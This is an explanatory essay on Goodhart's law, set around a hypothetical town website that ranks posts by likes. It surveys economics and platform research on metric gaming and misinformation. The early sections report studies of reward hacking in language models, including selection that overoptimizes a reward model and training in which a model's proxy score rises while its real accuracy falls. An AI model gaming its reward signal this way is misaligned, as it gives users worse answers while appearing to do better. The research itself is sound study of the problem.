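Researchers had often seen quality fall under heavy selection, but they had rarely measured the relationship carefully because that takes a large number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a substitute for the human judges.

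Developers of language models often use a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, to score new answers. Its score is meant to measure what people prefer, which is the goal. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them, using the smaller models' scores as the measure.

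In one set of experiments, a language model wrote *n* answers to each question and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest. The language model itself didn't change, so this is pure selection, and a larger *n* is like choosing the front-page post from a bigger pile. As *n* grew, the gold score of the chosen answer rose and then fell. The researchers found that the following curve fitted well:

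gain in gold score = *d* × (*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*) measures how strong the selection is. It grows slowly, from 2.4 when *n* is 1,000 to 3.2 when *n* is 60,000. *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how fast the harm builds up. The gain is greatest at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to zero at twice that value, where picking the highest-scoring answer is no better than taking the first one. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores.

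Gao and colleagues point out that the regressional form can't explain the fall, because quality always rises with the measure when luck is normally distributed. They attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better, and heavy selection then picks answers far longer than any in the data.

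Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, and the scores seemed to have thin tails. Thin-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't make quality fall, so they suspect that the errors depend on quality and that answers that win because of error tend to be worse than average. They acknowledge that a better search might find thick tails, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had them.

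A model produced the gold score, so these experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people want. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids that problem by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. With several reward models picking answers, accuracy again rose and then fell as *n* increased. Accuracy kept improving under a more cautious selection rule, so having more answers to choose from doesn't inevitably cause the fall.

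Not every imperfect measure produces this curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out four possibilities: quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case of a wrong measure that does no harm, in which every score is too high by the same amount and the ranking is still perfect. Adding ten likes to every post on the town site would likewise leave the front page unchanged.

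The peak's position depends partly on how much evidence went into the measure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the selection experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 8,192 answers per question. They trained the smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Using 500 times as much data raises that square root by only about 40%. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

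Their theory also implies that selection should become stricter as the data grow, but only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. Selecting less strictly than that misses some of the possible improvement, and selecting more strictly risks going past the peak. If the same holds for likes, the town site should select less strictly when only a few members have voted.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the problem persists when developers train a model towards the score instead of selecting among its answers. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2%, after about 240 steps. By step 600 its gold score had fallen, while the score it was trained on had climbed to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal-reasoning model on 320 questions before and after training. Training turned 141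 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also became 86 words longer on average and included more citations.

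## How effort shifts towards whatever raises the count

Choosing posts by their likes can mislead the town site's operators even if nobody changes their behaviour. Once people start acting on the count, this method can also fail in the two ways that Manheim and Garrabrant call causal and adversarial.

### Causal and adversarial failure

In the causal form of Goodhart's law, the people who rely on the measure notice that the count and the goal are correlated, act to raise one or both, and so weaken the correlation themselves. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases, according to what those people act on.

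People judged by a count might change it directly. For example, a teacher who raises her pupils' grades without teaching them anything makes the grades useless as evidence of learning.

The site's operators might also change a step between the goal and the count. Suppose accurate posts get more likes because the local paper tends to quote them, and its readers then visit the site. If the operators persuade the paper to quote every post, likes will go up but will no longer depend on accuracy.

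The operators might instead act on something that causes both accuracy and likes. Authors who know the town well probably write posts that are more accurate and better liked. If the operators put every author through a thorough course on the river and the roads, accuracy and likes should both rise. But the remaining differences in likes will come mostly from jokes and timing, so the count will be a worse guide to accuracy than before.

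This can happen even when people understand how things work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who has an accurate model of the wind in an area but invalidates it by building enough windmills there.

In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, someone uses the metric to pursue a goal of their own. A councillor who wants residents to believe the bridge is on schedule can save his best jokes for posts where he says it is. If the jokes earn those posts the most likes, operators who select the most-liked posts end up promoting his message, even though nobody offered him a reward.

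If the operators do offer a reward, they risk what economists call a cobra effect. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. On the town site, a weekly prize for the most-liked post might lead an author to buy likes, or to draft ten posts and publish only the one she expects to do best. Choosing among drafts involves no deceit, but it means she is selecting by likes before the operators do, which makes the problems of luck and extreme counts worse.

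### Dividing effort between tasks

Most authors will do nothing as blatant as buying likes, but a reward for likes affects how they spend the few hours a week they have for the site. The standard economic treatment of this problem, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), starts from the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests, and preferred a fixed salary.

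Holmstrom and Milgrom show that opponents of tying teachers' pay to test scores can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. Much of their analysis assumes that the burden of work depends only on the total attention a worker gives it. She then puts her next hour wherever it earns the most, so if one task pays and another doesn't, she spends no time on the unpaid task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for speed makes the builder put all his effort into speed. With a fixed wage, he still does some work, because the model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, and within that limit he doesn't mind how he divides his time. The owner can then ask him to be careful, so the owner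 does best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

They also compare fast-food restaurants. A franchisee at a chain such as McDonald's or Burger King kept at least 90% of extra sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive pay. The franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, so she has a reason not to sacrifice it for this month's sales. This fits the theory, though franchisees may also differ from salaried managers in other ways.

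### A worked example

Suppose an author can put effort into fact-checking, *a*, and sensational framing, *b*. Each gets more tiresome the more she does, and the total burden on her is (*a*² + *b*²)/2. Checking benefits readers but framing somewhat misleads them, so her work is worth *a* − 0.5*b* to them. Framing attracts likes more easily than checking does, so the number of likes is *a* + 3*b*.

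The site pays her *w* for each unit of the count. Another unit of checking earns her *w* and costs her *a*, so she stops when *a* = *w*. Another unit of framing earns her 3*w* and costs her *b*, so she stops when *b* = 3*w*. This gives:

count = *w* + 3 × 3*w* = 10*w*

value to readers = *w* − 0.5 × 3*w* = −0.5*w*

Any reward therefore lowers the value to readers, and a bigger reward lowers it more. The count goes up, and the author does more checking than she did without the reward, so the harm comes entirely from the framing.

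Now suppose framing adds only 1*b* to the count. She chooses *a* = *b* = *w*, and the value to readers is 0.5*w*. The net gain is this value minus the cost of her effort, *w*². We leave out the payment because it only moves money from the site to her. The net gain, 0.5*w* − *w*², reaches its maximum of 0.0625 when *w* = 0.25. If the site could reward checking directly, it would pay 1 per unit, she would choose *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the net gain would be 0.5, eight times as much.

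Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the example assumes that framing doesn't make checking any harder, which makes rewards look less harmful. If both had to be done in the same few hours, a reward for likes would also reduce checking.

### Distortion as an angle

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the same model in general form. Let the value to readers be *f*₁*a* + *f*₂*b* and the count be *g*₁*a* + *g*₂*b*. The best reward is then:

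*w* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²) = (length of *f* / length of *g*) × cos *θ*

Here *f* and *g* are arrows on a graph with checking along one axis and framing along the other. *f* points in the direction of effort that readers value, *g* points in the direction that the site rewards, and *θ* is the angle between them. The economist George Baker proposed using this angle to measure distortion, according to *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006). At 0° the site rewards exactly the mix of effort that readers want. At 90° the reward produces effort that has no net value to them, and beyond 90° it does harm.

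| What the site pays for | Angle | Best reward | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + 3*b* | 98° | 0 | 0 |
| *a* + *b* | 72° | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| *a* alone | 27° | 1 | 0.5 |

For the first row, the formula gives a reward of −0.05, which would penalize authors for their likes. Authors could avoid the penalty by writing posts that nobody likes, so the operators' best choice is a reward of zero. In the other rows, the net gain is proportional to the square of cos *θ*, so it falls quickly as the angle widens.

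The lengths of the arrows matter much less than the angle between them, because the operators can make up for a change in length by changing the rate of pay, but no rate of pay can correct the angle. If every bit of effort produced ten times as many likes, the operators could pay a tenth as much per like and get the same posts.

A high correlation between the count and the value to readers also doesn't mean that the angle is small. Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up this confusion, using a company's earnings and its share price as the example. Both may rise and fall with the economy, yet a manager whose pay depends on this year's earnings will still neglect the long term. Similarly, a flood makes every post about the river both more useful and better liked, so the town site could have a correlation close to 1 and an angle of 98°. The angle describes what happens to the value when authors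 work to raise the count, and a correlation based on past variation doesn't show this.

Baker had already shown in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) that paying for something other than the real objective generally falls short of the best possible result, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), he describes performance measures by their distortion and the risk they impose. A count that depends heavily on luck makes an author's income unpredictable, and if she dislikes that, the best reward is smaller still.

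### Rewards the operators don't control

The first row of the table suggests paying nothing for likes, but that may not be enough. As Kaarbøe and Olsen point out, teachers can have a reason to teach to the test even if no bonus depends on it, since good scores may persuade the school that they are talented and lead to a higher salary later. An author on the town site may likewise hope that a record of well-liked posts will get her a job at the local paper, which can look at her likes even if the operators don't pay for them.

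Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure ones to someone else. The operators could let authors compete for likes and pay a few residents a fixed fee to check claims. This would protect the checking but would not address the framing.

Firms can also choose people who care about what the measure misses. Chaigneau (2026) shows that firms do best to hire managers whose preferences lean towards the poorly measured parts of the job, because the firm can then reward the well-measured parts strongly without the rest suffering. He thinks this may explain why companies committed to social and environmental goals often hire chief executives who share those goals, yet tie little of the executives' pay to them.

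On the town site, this would mean recruiting authors who hate being wrong. If such an author gets satisfaction worth *k* from each unit of checking, she chooses *a* = *w* + *k*, and with the original count the value to readers is *k* − 0.5*w*. The site does better with her than with an author who doesn't care, but it would do better still if it also stopped paying for likes. Her conscience keeps her from neglecting the checking, but in this example it doesn't discourage sensational framing.

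### Authors in competition

Authors also compete for a limited number of places on the page. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model this competition as a game. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into it. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Readers like quality and dislike tricks, though some tolerate tricks better than others, and they won't read a post that isn't worth their time. The platform shows each reader the most engaging post she would be willing to read. A creator's payoff is 1 for reaching a reader, minus the effort of making the post. Immorlica and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing her own choices.

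In a simple version of the model, a post with quality *q* and tricks *g* gets engagement *q* + *g* and is worth *q* − *g* to every reader. Each unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort, and each unit of tricks takes *γ*, which is less than 1. If a post has more quality than tricks, its creator can add tricks to get more engagement with little effort and without losing the reader, so she adds them until *g* = *q*. After that, she can add more tricks only if she also adds quality. The posts with the most clickbait are therefore also the ones with the most quality, because readers put up with clickbait only if the post is still worth reading.

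Immorlica and colleagues checked this prediction against a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds. They measured gaming by a tweet's anger and quality by its number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is poor evidence for the theory, because likes are themselves a form of engagement. Under the theory, tricks raise engagement, so angry tweets would get more likes whether or not they were better.

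In the model, making tricks harder to produce can also lower the quality of what people read. Suppose a creator is willing to spend an hour on a post. If tricks take no time, she spends all 60 minutes on quality and adds as many tricks as the reader will tolerate. If a unit of tricks takes half as long as a unit of quality, she spends 40 minutes on quality and 20 on the matching tricks. With two competing creators, the average quality of the post a reader sees is 2/(3(1 + *γ*)), where *γ* is the effort a unit of tricks takes relative to a unit of quality. This average falls from 0.67 when tricks take no effort to 0.44 when *γ* is 0.5, and approaches 0.33 as tricks become almost as much work as quality.

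Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort on working out how to game them. But their result covers only tricks that still take less effort than quality. In the simple version, if tricks took even slightly more effort than quality, creators would give them up altogether and average quality would return to 0.67. So a crackdown might be worse than none unless it made tricks harder than quality. The result also assumes that all readers are alike. When readers differ enough in what they tolerate, creators aim at separate groups, and none has much reason to work on quality for so small an audience. Quality can then be very low even if tricks take no effort. In some such cases the platform would get more engagement by ranking posts by quality.

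Another of their results compares ranking by engagement with showing posts at random. Suppose readers are all alike and a post made with no effort is worth something to them, say 0.5. Under random selection, creators have no reason to make an effort, so each post is worth 0.5 to readers. Under engagement ranking, if tricks take no effort, creators add them until every post is worth 0. Engagement ranking therefore leaves readers worse off than random selection, and this remains true when tricks take effort. If an effortless post is worth 0 or less, readers end up with 0 under either system. With two kinds of reader, either system can be better for readers. In the examples given, engagement ranking is better only when the two kinds don't differ too much.

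This is not a good argument for random selection on the town site, where the goal is accuracy. In the example, no work on quality goes into the randomly selected posts, while the posts that engagement ranking selects have an average quality of 0.67. Readers prefer the random posts only because tricks spoil the others.

A bigger difficulty in applying the model to accuracy is that it assumes readers can see how good a post is and will leave if it isn't good enough. In the model, that risk forces creators to match their tricks with quality. But a resident who can recognise a lurid headline still can't tell, when she reads a post, whether the bridge will reopen by March. If readers can't detect poor fact-checking, an author can skip the checking and add as much framing as readers will tolerate.

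### Authors who are better at gaming than others

If gaming gave every author the same number of extra likes, the operators could subtract that number without losing any information. In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik study what happens when people differ in their ability to game. A high count might then belong to a good author or to a skilful self-promoter. As the rewards for a high count increase, skilful self-promoters game more, and the count becomes a worse measure of quality and a better measure of skill at gaming.

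*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022) proposes giving such data less weight than seems justified. To see why, suppose each author's like count would equal the quality of her posts if nobody gamed. Authors also differ in their skill at attracting extra likes. Skill and quality each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. The operators estimate each author's quality by multiplying her count by a weight, measuring both quality and count from their averages, and use the estimate to decide how much space she gets on the front page. The greater the weight, the more an extra like is worth to her, so suppose that the likes she gains by gaming equal the weight times her skill.

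If the weight is 1, half the variance in the counts comes from gaming, so the operators should lower the weight to 0.5. That makes gaming less worthwhile, and its variance falls to a quarter of its previous level, at which point the best weight is 0.8. Operators who keep recalculating will settle at about 0.68, the only weight that is right for the amount of gaming it causes. The average squared error of their estimates is then 0.32, compared with 1 if they either ignored the count or gave it a weight of 1.

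The operators can do slightly better by announcing a weight of 0.59 and sticking to it, which reduces the error to 0.29. Moving a little below 0.68 hardly affects how well they use the existing counts, but it improves the counts by discouraging gaming. Sticking to 0.59 is hard because, with the milder gaming it produces, the best weight would be 0.74. If authors expect the operators to switch to 0.74, they will game accordingly.

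In this example, gaming makes the posts harder to tell apart but no worse, as did the bought likes that made the count useless as a measure. Giving the count less weight would also help in the earlier example, where framing misled readers, but for a different reason, which is that authors would do less framing.

### When chasing the count improves the posts

People who want likes may also write better posts. Gibbons mentions the economist Edward Lazear's study of a company that fits car windscreens. When the company replaced fixed salaries with payment per windscreen, output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the scheme attracted workers who did well under it. Gibbons considers this an exception, because few jobs are so narrowly defined and easy to monitor.

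Some models of online platforms treat nearly all effort to raise engagement as an improvement in quality. In *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, the marketing researcher Felicia Nguyen (2025; not the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen) defines the quality of a creator's work as the probability that a viewer engages with it. Research and editing raise that probability, but so does skill with titles and thumbnails. She explicitly rules out manipulation of the recorded engagement. She finds that platforms should guarantee newcomers some early exposure and pay a bounty to those whose early engagement passes a threshold. This seems reasonable if the platform wants engagement, but the model can't show that the bounty would make posts more accurate, because it doesn't distinguish an accurate post from an appealing one.

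A catchy headline can be an improvement for one goal and gaming for another. Suppose the count is again *a* + 3*b*, but *b* now stands for clear, lively headlines that help residents find what they need, so the value to readers is *a* + 0.5*b*. The angle is then 45°, the best reward is 0.25 and the net gain is 0.3125, so rewarding likes works fairly well. If the operators care only about accuracy, and headlines neither help nor harm it, the value is *a*. The best reward then falls to 0.1 and the net gain to 0.05, compared with 0.5 for rewarding checking directly. The gain is small because most of the work the site rewards doesn't serve its goal.

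Chasing likes can also improve accuracy indirectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the case for rewarding test scores is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones. Similarly, an author who visits the river gauge every morning to be first with the news may come to understand the river and forecast it more accurately.

The operators can't tell from the likes whether the author's framing misleads readers, helps them or makes no difference. In the worked example, her choices depend only on what the site rewards, so the count rises by 10*w* in all three cases. To find out, the operators would have to check whether posts written since the reward began were right more often than earlier ones.

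## Why engagement is easier to move than accuracy

In the worked example, a unit of framing brought in three times as many likes as a unit of checking. We simply assumed that ratio, and with other assumptions a reward for likes did some good. The usual argument that engagement really is easier to raise than accuracy has four premises:

1. Engagement records how a post appeals to people when they see it, whereas its accuracy shows later or never.
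2. An honest author can say only what she believes to be true, while a dishonest one can say whatever appeals most.
3. People can buy reactions or automate them.
4. Readers seldom check a post, and rarely bear the cost if it is wrong.

These reasons are separate, so the argument can hold even if one of them is wrong. An author who wants twice as many likes usually has easier ways to get them than being right more often. This doesn't mean that accurate posts get few likes.

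### First impressions

A like records how good a post seems. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, compares this to selling apples only by their looks, which would leave shoppers with beautiful apples that taste bland. On the town site, members react in January to the claim that the bridge will reopen by March. If the bridge is still shut in April, hardly anyone will go back and withdraw a like. For other posts, such as those about why the river flooded, the town may never find out for certain what is true.

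Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that a like takes one click and no reading, while a reply requires someone to read the post and write something. They compared posts on X (formerly Twitter) about the 2024 US election that had the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on posts that linked to low-credibility websites and 46.4% on posts that linked to high-credibility ones. A post that links to a low-credibility website may still be accurate, and these posts didn't necessarily get more engagement overall. But a site that counts only likes will miss more of the response to posts that link to high-credibility websites.

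Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Popular questions attract more votes, so the researchers ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question. They used a language model to score answers for explicit reasoning, emotional appeal and expressiveness. Higher engagement was associated mainly with emotional appeal and expressiveness, and answers with more explicit reasoning did slightly worse, if anything. An answer can be right without showing its reasoning, so these results are evidence of what readers respond to but only indirect evidence about accuracy.

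One reply is that good work attracts engagement too. Members who know about bridges can recognise a sound post about a bridge, so the like count on the town site started out as decent evidence. Research on real platforms offers some support. In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) trained models to predict likes and shares from the text of posts, after adjusting for the author's followers and the time of posting. On Mastodon, which mostly shows posts in chronological order, posts with more reasoning and nuance got more shares. On X, among posts without links, those with more reasoning and nuance got fewer. Bad news doesn't always get more engagement, either. According to *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), negative news posts in six countries got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other news posts.

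What appeals to readers varies by site, and on some sites they like a reasoned style. But an author can learn that style without checking the facts. A long, careful-sounding post about load tests and concrete curing times may do very well on a site full of engineers even if it gets the month wrong.

Platforms have tried asking users directly whether a post was informative or worth their time, but this doesn't solve the problem. In Cunningham's experience, the answers mostly follow engagement, and people often rate misinformation as informative. This is what one would expect if readers can't tell from a post whether it is accurate, however carefully they read it.

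### A wider choice of headlines

Cunningham also imagines honest publishers, who choose the most appealing headlines from those that are true, and dishonest publishers, who choose the most appealing headlines whether or not they are true. A publisher who never checks whether headlines are true can fall into the second group without wanting to deceive anyone.

Suppose an honest publisher can choose from 10 true headlines, and a dishonest one can choose from 10 other true headlines and 30 false ones. Each headline's appeal is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the false ones are no more appealing on average than the true ones. Each publisher prints one headline.

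Each of the 50 headlines is equally likely to be the most appealing. Whichever publisher has the most appealing headline will print it, so it is also the more appealing of the two that readers see. Since 30 of the 50 headlines are false, the more appealing headline that readers see is false 60% of the time.

The honest publisher's headline is never false and the dishonest publisher's is false 75% of the time (30 out of 40), so 37.5% of published headlines are false. A reader who always picks the more appealing of the two headlines gets a false one 60% of the time, four times as often as a reader who always picks the less appealing one (15%).

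The dishonest publisher has the more appealing headline 80% of the time simply because he has four times as many to choose from. A single dishonest publisher among many honest ones still has an outsized effect:

| Publishers | Published headlines that are false | Chance that the most appealing one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 honest, 1 dishonest | 37.5% | 60% |
| 9 honest, 1 dishonest | 7.5% | 23% |
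| 1 honest with 40 true headlines, 1 dishonest | 37.5% | 37.5% |

In the last case, the honest publisher has found as many true headlines as the dishonest one has true and false ones combined, so a headline's appeal is no longer evidence of whether it is true. An honest publisher can make up the disadvantage by looking harder, but finding thirty more true things to say about the bridge might take weeks, while inventing thirty takes an afternoon.

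### Readers who learn to discount

Cunningham expects readers to notice that the most exciting headlines are often false, and adds a version of the model in which they do. Each reader sees one headline without knowing who published it. The story is worth as much to her as the headline suggests if the publisher is honest, and nothing otherwise. The more value she expects from the story, the more likely she is to click.

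Suppose there are 80 honest headlines, whose appeal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 dishonest ones, whose publishers can give them any appeal they like. If all 20 had an appeal of 1, readers would learn that such headlines are nearly always false and would stop clicking. The dishonest publishers therefore choose different levels of appeal, until none of them could get more clicks by changing theirs.

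For that to happen, every level of appeal they use must have the same value to a reader, *κ*. A headline with appeal *s* is worth *s* multiplied by the chance that it is honest, so that chance must be *κ*/*s*. There are then (*s* − *κ*)/*κ* dishonest headlines for every honest one at that level. With *κ* = 0.5, this ratio rises from 0 at an appeal of 0.5 to 1 at an appeal of 1, and averages one half. Forty of the honest headlines fall in that range, so it holds exactly 20 dishonest ones.

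So the 40 headlines with an appeal below 0.5 are all true, while a third of the other 60 are false, rising to half at the very top. Readers' beliefs are exactly right on average. They expect to get 0.5 from any headline with an appeal above 0.5, so they click on all of those equally often. Discounting has removed the extra reward for being very sensational, but clicks are still a sign of falsehood, because every false headline is among the 60 that get the most clicks. Discounting has also hurt honest publishers with surprising news, because readers treat a true headline with an appeal of 1 as if it were worth half that.

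This depends on readers not recognizing the authors. Cunningham thinks newspapers avoid the headlines that would sell the most copies today because those headlines would lose them readers later. The town site could work similarly, since members see the same names for years and could learn to discount a particular author. That protection is weaker in a feed full of strangers, or where an author with a bad reputation can open a new account.

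### Rewriting a post for attention

Törnberg's study also gives some idea of how much engagement an author might gain by sticking less closely to the facts. He wrote nine neutral statements, such as an announcement that people could send written comments to a consultation. The language model GPT-5-mini rewrote them in eight styles, including angry, populist, personal and purely informational. For each platform, the model trained on that platform's posts then picked the version with the highest predicted engagement.

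He did this under two rules. "Strict-factual" versions had to stay close to the original in meaning and share much of its wording. "Attention-seeking" versions had to stay on topic but could change the emphasis and framing more. The table gives the average predicted gains over the original, in units based on the logarithm of likes plus shares.

| Platform | Strict-factual | Attention-seeking | Ratio |
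|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.087 | 0.396 | 4.6 |
| Bluesky | 0.095 | 0.457 | 4.8 |
| Mastodon | 0.098 | 0.591 | 6.0 |

Across the platforms, the versions written to attract attention became more personal and more moralising, and they introduced opponents. The consultation notice, for example, became a first-person post by someone who was sending in a comment and told readers that "they can't ignore us if enough voices show up".

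Törnberg warns that nobody fact-checked the rewrites, so the results don't show that platforms cause misinformation. "Strict-factual" means only that a rewrite stayed close to the original, and an attention-seeking rewrite may still be accurate. The consultation post would be true if its author was sending in a comment.

There are other reasons to be careful with the ratios. A looser rule allows everything a stricter one does and more, so with the same pool of rewrites it can never do worse. This is Cunningham's point about choice, and it means that only the size of the gap is informative. The gains are also predicted, and picking the version with the highest prediction tends to overstate them, just as the most-liked posts tend to be worse than their counts suggest. On X and Bluesky, the correlation between predicted and actual engagement was only about 0.3.

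The gap appeared even on Mastodon, where reasoning and nuance did best. Authors on a platform that rewards a more thoughtful style can still gain more by changing the message than by reporting it faithfully.

### True and false news on Twitter

If the first two premises are right, false posts should tend to get more engagement than true ones. In the best-known test of this, *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced how claims investigated by six fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Their data covered about 126,000 *cascades*, unbroken chains of retweets from a single original tweet, involving about 3 million people.

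Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than truths, after adjusting for the original author's followers, activity, verification and time on Twitter. True claims took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people as false ones. People who spread falsehoods had fewer followers, so a bigger audience doesn't explain the difference.

Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty might encourage retweets. They compared the claims that about 5,000 users retweeted with the tweets those users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false claims differed more from what the users had already seen. Replies to false claims also expressed more surprise and disgust. This fits Cunningham's model, since people who are free to make things up can say more surprising things. The researchers don't claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

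The main criticism is that the data leave out ordinary true claims, such as an accurate bus timetable, because fact-checkers investigate claims that look doubtful or important. Vosoughi and colleagues had anticipated part of this and asked three students to check a second sample, of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The results were nearly identical. But they had found these cascades with software for detecting rumours, so ordinary accurate news was probably still missing.

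The result can reverse when the claims are chosen differently. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, used 15,256 tweets that volunteers had checked in a Twitter pilot scheme called Birdwatch. Misleading tweets got about 37% fewer retweets than the others. The volunteers tended to check famous accounts, which had about 40 times as many followers as those in the 2018 data. They also judged only 872 of the tweets not to be misleading, and an accurate tweet that someone bothers to defend is not typical. Drolsbach and Pröllochs claim that the choice of sample matters a great deal, but not that their own is more representative.

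Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, collected every post that linked to a news site on seven platforms in January 2024, more than 10 million in all. They used expert ratings of the sites instead of choosing individual claims, and compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts so that popular users couldn't distort the result. A user's links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and shares than the same user's links to the highest-quality ones. Lower-quality links had the advantage on all seven platforms, including Mastodon. High-quality news still got far more engagement in total, because people posted much more of it.

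The gap looks much larger in comparisons between publishers. On Facebook, posts by low-quality news outlets averaged 2,924 reactions and posts by high-quality outlets averaged 915, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). But outlets also differ in their subjects and readers, and the comparison by Mosleh and colleagues largely removes those differences.

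Cunningham notes that figures like these can also mislead in another way. Suppose appeal and quality are unrelated, but a platform pushes down low-quality posts. People will then see low-quality posts only if they are very appealing, so quality and engagement will be negatively correlated among visible posts. Such a correlation may therefore partly reflect the platform's efforts to improve what it shows.

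*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) reanalysed the data from the 2018 study and confirmed its conclusion that false claims had larger cascades. It also found that true and false cascades of the same size had almost the same shape. False claims seem to spread in much the same way as true ones, except that each person who sees them is more likely to pass them on. Some people have thought that the reanalysis refuted the 2018 study, and Lapointe, in *Does False News Travel Faster?*, traces how a report presented it as a refutation.

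The 7% is probably the best estimate of how much an ordinary user gains from worse sources, although a site's quality is only a rough indicator of whether a given post is true. The advantage is small and doesn't support the idea that falsehood dominates social media. But it is an average over all of a user's posts, and Cunningham's model suggests that the problem is worse among the few most appealing ones.

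### The price of a like

An author can also buy likes from fake accounts without changing her post. Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, so someone who wants a thousand fake accounts needs a thousand working numbers. Vendors with racks of SIM cards supply them. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these vendors' prices daily. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

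The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. One verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. It cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. Worldwide, an account on X or Instagram averaged $0.10, one on TikTok $0.11 and one on WhatsApp $1.02.

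Some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. At the average British price, 50 accounts on the town site would cost $5 if every attempt worked, or about $24 if only 21% did and the vendor gave no refunds.

Ready-made reactions are cheaper still. The index's website quotes prices from *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, a report by the NATO-accredited research centre NATO StratCom COE. According to the report, €10 could buy 90,000 views, 10,000 likes (a tenth of a cent each) or 200 comments (five cents each). These prices are several years old and apply to large platforms. The report also found that platforms had become worse overall at preventing manipulation.

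Money can also improve accuracy, but only if it pays for research. To predict when a bridge will open, for example, someone has to call the contractor and read the council's minutes, and the bridge may still open later than predicted.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false news spread further than true news even after they removed automated accounts from their data, which makes it harder to blame bots for its success. When they included the bots, true and false news both spread faster, by about the same amount. People can buy likes for accurate posts too. But the third premise doesn't require fake reactions to favour falsehood. As in the earlier example of bought likes, they can make the count unreliable even if they land on good and bad posts alike. Bought likes may also attract real ones, if readers tend to like what others have liked.

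### Who checks, and who pays

Suppose a resident needs 20 minutes to check a post about which road is open. Such posts are wrong 40% of the time, and following a wrong one adds ten minutes to her trip. She loses 4 minutes on average by trusting the post, so checking it isn't worth her time. If 1,000 residents reason the same way, they lose about 67 hours in total, most of which one person could have saved by spending 20 minutes checking the post and sharing the result.

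Readers may not make this calculation at all. Li and Gao cite research by Moravec and colleagues, who measured brain activity and found that social media users largely fail to deliberate about headlines that fit what they already believe.

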